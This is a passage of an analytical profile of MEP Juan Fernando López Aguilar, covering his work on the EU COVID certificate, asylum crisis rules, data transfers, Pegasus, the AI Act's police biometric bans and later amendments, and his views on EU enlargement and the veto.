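Widening the case may also have weakened it tactically, since ministers who were unwilling to vote on judges were unlikely to find it easier to vote on sex education. The Council resumed its hearings in 2021 but never voted on the risk. Polish voters removed PiS from government in 2023. Agence Europe's *European Commission considers that there is no longer a clear risk* reports that the Commission announced on 6 May 2024 that it intended to close the procedure. In the meantime, fines and withheld EU funds had put more pressure on Warsaw than Article 7 did.

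### The EU Digital COVID Certificate

His next large file, a common certificate for travellers, had to move much faster. By early 2021, governments had imposed different tests and quarantines, and border staff could not easily check a vaccination record from another country. The Commission proposed the certificate in March and hoped to have it ready for the summer.

The certificate showed that its holder had been vaccinated against COVID-19, tested negative or recovered from the disease. The issuing authority signed each one digitally, and an inspector could scan its QR code and check the signature against a list of public keys. Medical data did not have to pass through a central EU database, and inspectors in other countries could not keep it. The certificate was free, on paper or on a phone. Governments that waived restrictions for vaccinated travellers had to accept EU-authorised vaccines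 and could choose whether to accept others.

Many MEPs worried that the certificate would favour people already vaccinated, when younger adults were still waiting for their vaccines and a test could cost more than a cheap flight. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings of 28 April 2021* (2024) lists the certificate and the affordability of testing as subjects of the same debate. López Aguilar wanted free tests for everyone and no further travel restrictions for certificate holders.

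He got some of what he wanted. The Commission promised €100 million towards tests, but governments did not have to make them free. Governments could also still impose extra restrictions if necessary and proportionate to protect public health. Parliament approved the regulation in June 2021 by 546 votes to 93, with 51 abstentions, and it applied from 1 July, less than four months after the proposal.

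The other objection was that a travel document would become a pass for daily life. López Aguilar presented the certificate as a way to restore free movement, and the regulation stated that nobody needed one to travel. But it also left governments free to use the certificate domestically if they passed their own law. France soon required a pass in restaurants, and Italy required one at work. The EU had not ordered either measure, though its technology made both easier.

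He was also rapporteur for the one-year extension that Parliament approved in June 2022. The case for the extension was weaker, because the Omicron variant had spread widely among vaccinated people and a vaccination certificate was now a much poorer guide to whether its holder was infectious. The scheme ended on 30 June 2023, and the World Health Organization took over its technology for a global network. The scheme clearly gave Europe a common standard, but it is harder to tell whether it restored much travel, since infections were falling when it began.

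### The asylum crisis regulation

The third file took almost four years. In March 2020, Greece stopped accepting asylum applications for a month after Turkey encouraged migrants to cross the border. EU law had no agreed procedure for such a situation or for deciding how much other countries had to help. About 23,000 people reached the Canary Islands by boat that year.

In September 2020 the Commission proposed a crisis regulation as part of a new pact on migration and asylum, and López Aguilar became the regulation's rapporteur. When he spoke to The Parliament Magazine a year later, the pact was stuck in the Council, and he blamed governments for denying the "binding solidarity" they had accepted in the Lisbon Treaty. He wanted them to stop treating migration as a threat and to manage it under European law. He also called for a rescue strategy and more legal routes, describing boats that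 had drifted as far as the Caribbean with dozens of bodies on board.

The regulation covers mass arrivals that overwhelm a country's asylum system, attempts by a foreign government or hostile group to destabilise a country by sending migrants to its border, and unforeseeable events such as a pandemic. A government that wants exceptions to the normal rules applies to the Commission. If the Commission agrees there is a crisis, the Council decides which exceptions to allow and what support the country should get, for a year at most.

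Under the exceptions, authorities can take up to four weeks to register a claim and can keep applicants in the border procedure for up to 18 weeks, rather than the usual maximum of 12. If a foreign state has sent the applicants, authorities can put all of them through that procedure. Other EU countries must help by taking in asylum seekers, paying money or providing other support. If those countries offer too few places, they may have to take responsibility for some claims from people already on their territory.

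Parliament had wanted compulsory relocation in a crisis but did not get it. It approved the rules on 10 April 2024 by 301 votes to 272, with 46 abstentions, the narrowest margin for any part of the pact. The Left and the Greens considered the rules too harsh, while much of the nationalist right rejected any duty to share responsibility.

Amnesty International and other rights organisations warned that the exceptions would weaken protection just when people most needed it and lead to more detention at the borders. They particularly disliked the clause on hostile states, which makes asylum seekers bear the consequences of a foreign government's actions.

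López Aguilar gave essentially the same answer he had given since 2021, that common rules and binding solidarity were better than leaving each government to act alone. This is a reasonable defence of having a regulation, because Greece had acted without anyone's permission in 2020, and a government now needs authorisation and faces a time limit. The argument is weaker as a defence of the particular exceptions, many of which the Council had wanted more than Parliament. The regulation also leaves the decision to the Council, the institution he trusted least on migration.

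### American surveillance and Pegasus

The dispute over American access to European data resumed in July 2020, when the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement under which many companies sent personal data to the United States. López Aguilar presented LIBE's resolutions on what should replace it. In May 2023 Parliament adopted one of them, by 306 votes to 27 with 231 abstentions, urging the Commission not to approve the new EU-US Data Privacy Framework as it stood.

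MEPs accepted that the framework was an improvement, but objected that American agencies could still collect some data in bulk without prior independent approval and that the new review court for complaints would keep its decisions secret. The resolution did not bind the Commission, which approved the framework two months later. López Aguilar had doubted that the framework would survive in court, but the EU's General Court rejected a first challenge in September 2025.

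He also sat on the committee that Parliament set up in March 2022 to investigate Pegasus, a program made by the Israeli company NSO Group that can take over a mobile phone. Jeroen Lenaers chaired the committee and Sophie in 't Veld was its rapporteur. The subject was uncomfortable for a Spanish Socialist because researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto had identified at least 65 people linked to the Catalan independence movement as targets of spyware, and Spain's intelligence service acknowledged spying on 18 of them with a judge's approval. Spyware had also infected the phone of Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister. In June 2023 Parliament called for strict conditions on the use of spyware and for a full investigation in Spain.

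LIBE was also one of the two committees that led Parliament's work on the AI Act during his second term.

### A "union in law"

His legislative work reflected a fairly consistent idea of what the EU is. He told The Parliament Magazine that it has no common ethnicity, language or religion and is instead "a union in law". He called a government's disregard for the Court of Justice "the final frontier", because there would be little left to hold the members together. His academic work on Spain had a similar basis, since he had looked for regional differences in the Constitution rather than in people's sense of identity.

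He describes himself as a European federalist and admits that most people don't share that ambition. In the interview, he called for majority voting on foreign policy, a rapid intervention force and an EU budget tied to the results of European elections. He criticized the Council most. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, home affairs ministers concentrated on preventing irregular arrivals, a response he called "unfair and petty". He wanted humanitarian help for the Afghans most at risk, especially women, journalists and human rights activists.

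In *El Parlamento Europeo*, López Aguilar (2023) argued that the European Parliament has no democratic deficit, because citizens elect it directly, and no lack of powers. It passes laws and budgets, elects the Commission's president and can dismiss the Commission by a two-thirds vote. He called it the most powerful parliament in Europe because its laws bind national parliaments.

Critics usually point out that MEPs cannot introduce legislation and can only ask the Commission to do so. López Aguilar compared this to the *proposición no de ley*, a motion by which Spanish deputies urge their government to act, and added that bills from Spanish deputies seldom become law anyway. The comparison supports the critics' point more than he intended, because a Spanish deputy's group can also table a bill, which an MEP's group cannot do.

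Some of his other claims also need qualifying. He considered it undeniable that an overwhelming share of national legislation comes from the EU, but the House of Commons Library found in 2010 that estimates for Britain could reasonably range from about 15% to 50%, depending on what was counted. Direct election doesn't settle the question of democracy, because small countries get more seats per person than large ones. A vote in Malta carries roughly ten times the weight of a vote in Germany. A federalist can defend this, as Americans defend their Senate, but the European Parliament is supposed to be the chamber that represents citizens.

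He did recognise a deficit of visibility. Europe has few media, parties or unions that operate across the continent, so voters hear little about what their MEPs do. He supported Parliament's May 2022 proposal to give every voter a second ballot, to elect 28 MEPs from Union-wide lists. The lead candidate on each list would also be that party's choice for president of the Commission. The plan needed unanimity in the Council, and governments had not agreed to it by the European elections of June 2024.

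## Artificial intelligence law and later parliamentary work, 2021 to 2026

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets stricter duties for AI systems that could do more harm. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or helps officials examine asylum claims. Their providers must manage the risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with a machine or an artificial image. The Act leaves most other software unregulated. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council added separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, with extra duties for the most powerful.

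The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, chiefly under the treaty article on the single market, so the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) had a strong claim to it. But the Commission used a second article, on personal data, for the limits on biometric identification by police, and LIBE is responsible for data protection. In December 2021 the leaders of the political groups gave the file to both committees. The rapporteurs named in their joint report (European Parliament, 2023) were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat from IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal from LIBE.

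López Aguilar co-chaired the joint work with Anna Cavazzini, the German Green who led IMCO, while the rapporteurs led the search for compromises. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* describes a debate on 30 June 2022 over about 3,000 amendments, in which members disagreed even about what counted as AI.

### Amendments on police use of AI

He had more direct influence on the text as an ordinary member who could sign amendments. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023) lists him as a signatory to more than 30 amendments to Articles 1, 2 and 5 alone, which cover the Act's purpose, scope and bans. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist who had written Parliament's 2021 resolution on AI in criminal law, is the first signatory on all of them. López Aguilar clearly supported the amendments, but Vitanov is more likely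 to have led the drafting.

The most important amendments concerned live biometric identification, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The Commission wanted to ban police from using it in public places except to search for victims of crime and missing children, prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or find people suspected of serious offences. López Aguilar signed amendments deleting all three exceptions. They also deleted the paragraphs on how a judge or another independent authority should approve each use, since a ban without exceptions would not need them.

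The Commission had exempted foreign police and international organisations from the Act when they used AI under law enforcement agreements with the EU or its members. López Aguilar proposed another amendment to remove this exemption, which is unsurprising after his committee's long arguments over American access to European data.

| Subject | Amendment he signed | Committee text, May 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
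| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live biometric identification in public places | Delete the three exceptions for police | Ban for all users, without exceptions | Ban for police, with three exceptions |
| Approval of each police use | Delete the rules, as no longer necessary | Deleted | Approval by a judge or independent authority, within limits set by national law |
| Foreign authorities working with EU police | Delete the exemption | Exemption only under an EU data protection decision or an agreement with safeguards | Exemption if they offer adequate safeguards for rights |

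Other MEPs took similar positions. Ten identical amendments deleted the first exception, and their signatories included both rapporteurs, the Greens, the Left and even an MEP from Vox, the Spanish radical-right party. The main resistance came from the centre-right, where three Swedish conservatives, including Arba Kokalari, proposed deleting the ban itself.

The committees adopted a compromise in May 2023 that replaced all these separate amendments, and Parliament endorsed the bans in June. *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) lists live identification and most identification from recorded footage among the bans. Police could still search recordings to prosecute serious crimes, but only with a judge's authorisation.

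Few people would object to exceptions that help police look for an abducted child, but a live system has to scan everyone to find one person. If it wrongly matched one face in a thousand, it would flag about 100 innocent people in a crowd of 100,000. Amnesty International UK quoted its adviser Mher Hakobyan as saying that there is "no human rights-compliant way" to use remote biometric identification. Amnesty welcomed Parliament's ban but was concerned that MEPs had left refugees and migrants without similar protection.

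The governments won back the exceptions in December 2023, after a trilogue that lasted around 38 hours. Spain held the presidency of the Council, so a government led by López Aguilar's party was negotiating for the member states against the position he had supported. Those who had signed the deletions lost on the main point, although the final exceptions are somewhat narrower than the Commission's. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system, and each country must pass its own law before its police can use one.

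He also signed ten proposals for new bans, three of them with Benifei. The committees merged proposals from different groups into a second compromise, so the bans in the May 2023 text were a collective product. That text banned predictive policing based on profiling, and emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. The final law weakened both bans. It forbids police from using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime, but allows systems that also use other evidence. It bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Border guards may therefore use emotion recognition, which the law classes as high-risk.

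The S&D group had also asked for an assessment of each high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before anyone used it. The committees required this from almost all organisations using such systems. The final law requires it mainly from public bodies and private companies providing public services, and from banks and insurers for certain decisions about customers.

There was a less visible dispute over which treaty article to base the law on. Parltrack's *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)* collects the changes signed by Sippel, a German Social Democrat whose name often appears beside López Aguilar's. One amendment would have based the whole regulation on the data protection article as well as the single market article, because AI systems process so much personal data. The final law uses the data protection article only for certain police uses, including biometric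 identification. It remains mostly a product safety law with some fundamental rights provisions, although LIBE had an equal share in writing it.

### López Aguilar on AI

In March 2024, the month Parliament gave the Act its final approval, López Aguilar spoke at a forum in Brussels on the legal guarantees for applying it. According to The Diplomat in Spain, he said that the regulation significantly affected human rights, including the right to honour, personal dignity and the confidentiality of communications. He added that his committee had worked to protect these freedoms and had argued for banning uses such as mass biometric recognition. The final text allowed some of what the committee had tried to ban.

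He was more combative about the technology giants, arguing that Parliament's job was to impose itself on them and their business model through obligations and, where necessary, penalties large enough to deter them. The Act includes such penalties for the banned uses, of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. He admitted that "legislation always comes behind reality", but thought lawmakers had a duty to follow events closely and respond to new problems.

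His concerns at the forum were individual rights and corporate power, a natural starting point for a constitutional lawyer who had chaired a civil liberties committee. He did not raise the possibility of AI causing a catastrophe. Another participant, Alberto de Gregorio of the Commission's legal service, came closer when he included AI's capacity to become autonomous among the worries behind the proposal. The Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons and loss of human control. These rules are a good example of the anticipation López Aguilar was asking for, because they require developers to look for dangers before anyone has suffered harm.

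### Constitutional affairs after July 2024

López Aguilar kept his seat in the June 2024 European election and stayed on LIBE as an ordinary member after giving up the chair. His main role moved to the constitutional affairs committee, where he became the S&D group's coordinator. The post is less visible to the public than a chair but gives him more say over who handles each file.

He also became rapporteur on a reform of EU electoral law. It was much smaller than Parliament's 2022 plan for Union-wide lists, which he had supported but which had stalled among the member states' governments. In November 2025 Parliament backed the reform, which would let MEPs delegate their plenary vote to a colleague during late pregnancy and after giving birth. Under the existing rules, a member who could not attend lost her vote. The change still requires unanimous agreement in the Council and approval by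 every member state under its own constitutional rules.

As shadow rapporteur on the 2025 rule of law report, he represented his group in negotiations on Parliament's response to the Commission's yearly review of courts, corruption, the media and other checks on government. The review has more limited consequences than the Article 7 procedure he had tried to revive against Poland, but it covers every member state, which partly addresses complaints about double standards. Since 2024 it has also covered some candidate countries.

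### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Parliament reopened the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules had taken effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to simplify some duties and postpone others. The rapporteurs this time were Kokalari, who in 2022 had wanted to delete the biometric ban, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal.

IMCO and LIBE approved their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The full Parliament adopted its position later that month by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. That position moved the deadline for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and policing from August 2026 to December 2027, and gave AI built into regulated products until August 2028. MEPs also wanted providers to keep working to improve their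 staff's understanding of AI, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the delay was meant to allow guidance and technical standards to be ready before companies had to comply. Without them, a small company might pay for expensive legal advice and still misjudge what the law required. MEPs preferred fixed dates so that everyone could plan. They also added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which make fake sexual images of real people without their consent.

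Digital rights groups objected that people denied a job or loan by a faulty AI system would have to wait longer for protection, and that companies that had prepared on time would gain nothing. They also feared that one delay would encourage lobbyists to ask for another. The practical argument for delay was strong by the spring of 2026, since nobody could produce the missing standards in a few weeks. But it did much less to excuse the EU institutions and standards bodies, which had known the deadline since 2024.

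Parliament gave the amendments its final approval on 16 June 2026, less than seven weeks before the original deadline. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as targeted. López Aguilar's 2024 remarks could support arguments for or against the amendments. The nudifier ban is the kind of response to events that he had called for, but the delay gave the companies he wanted to restrain more time without the new duties.

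### An "oasis of rights"

By the summer of 2026 he was writing with open anger about the EU's record on rights, mainly because of migration. On 2 July, Gultasli (2026) interviewed him for *The Return Regulation Is a Violation of EU Fundamental Values* about the regulation, which is meant to speed up the deportation of people with no right to stay, partly by allowing "return hubs" outside the EU. López Aguilar called it "a violation of EU fundamental values". He warned that the radical right's account of migration was increasingly shaping policy, and that the *cordon sanitaire*, the mainstream parties' refusal to work with the radical right, was eroding. Seat numbers in the Parliament support his concern, because since the 2024 election the centre-right European People's Party group and the groups to its right have together held a majority and can pass laws without the Socialists.

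Two weeks later, López Aguilar (2026) published the column *Pero... ¿cuándo se jodió el oasis de derechos de la UE?* in the Spanish edition of HuffPost. The title asks roughly when the EU's oasis of rights went to hell, recalling the famous question about Peru at the start of Mario Vargas Llosa's novel *Conversation in the Cathedral*. He began with the migration and asylum pact, which had started to apply on 12 June. He then turned to a meeting at the Commission's headquarters in late June, which he considered a "morally unbearable" further step in the decline of European standards. He wrote that many MEPs opposed this "turn towards darkness" and its denial of diversity and pluralism.

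Supporters of tougher return rules reply that only about one in five people ordered to leave the EU does so, and that voters will stop accepting asylum if refusals have no effect. This is a serious argument for making returns work, but it doesn't show that sending people to a country they have never lived in is compatible with their rights.

López Aguilar also has critics on his own side of the argument. Amnesty and others might answer the question in his column's title by pointing to April 2024, when Parliament passed the pact, including his own crisis regulation. He can fairly say that the pact at least obliged governments to help each other, while the Return Regulation mainly helps them remove people. But his regulation includes longer border procedures, so the pact and the Return Regulation differ less than the column's tone implies.

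### Enlargement and the veto

On 3 December 2026 López Aguilar presented a new book, *La difícil ampliación de la Unión Europea: Reformarse para crecer* ("The difficult enlargement of the European Union: reform in order to grow"), at the Parliament of the Canary Islands, where he had once led the opposition. He thinks the EU faces an unprecedented crossroads, Diario de Avisos (2026) reports. Ten countries with more than 147 million people hope to join while multilateral institutions are breaking down, imperialism has returned to the east of the continent and relations with the United States have become unpredictable.

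The population figure is that high only if it includes Turkey, which has over 85 million people and whose membership talks stalled in 2018. The other candidates together have roughly 60 million people, most of them in Ukraine. Admitting them would still be a very large enlargement, but a more manageable one.

He mainly argues that abolishing the veto and moving towards a federal Europe are "the essential condition" for a Union that is more influential, decisive, just and democratic. The EU has grown from six members to 27, but governments still decide foreign policy, taxation and the admission of new members unanimously. Each new member therefore adds another government that can block the rest. He told his audience that the Union could grow larger without becoming stronger.

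If every government had an independent 2% chance of vetoing a proposal, it would pass about 58% of the time with 27 members and 47% of the time with 37. Real vetoes are not independent, because a few governments use them repeatedly, as Hungary did under Viktor Orbán over aid to Ukraine, often to win concessions on something else. The veto is therefore already a problem with 27 members, and enlargement makes it more urgent.

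The usual alternative is a qualified majority, which for most EU laws means 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Smaller countries have reason to hesitate, because the veto is often their only way to stop larger ones on a matter they consider vital. The treaties allow national leaders to move many subjects to majority voting without a full treaty revision, but the leaders must agree unanimously and any national parliament can object. Candidates for membership might be easier to persuade than existing members, since the EU could make reform a condition of enlargement.

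The book also discusses AI regulation and digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to run its digital services without depending on foreign companies. López Aguilar's own files only partly support his argument for majority voting. The veto protected Poland under Article 7, but ministers never held even the first vote, which no single government could have blocked. Governments could adopt the AI Act and the Return Regulation by qualified majority, so a veto did not cause his side's main defeat on either. Majority voting would make the Union more decisive, as he says, but whether it also made the Union more just would depend on who held the majority.
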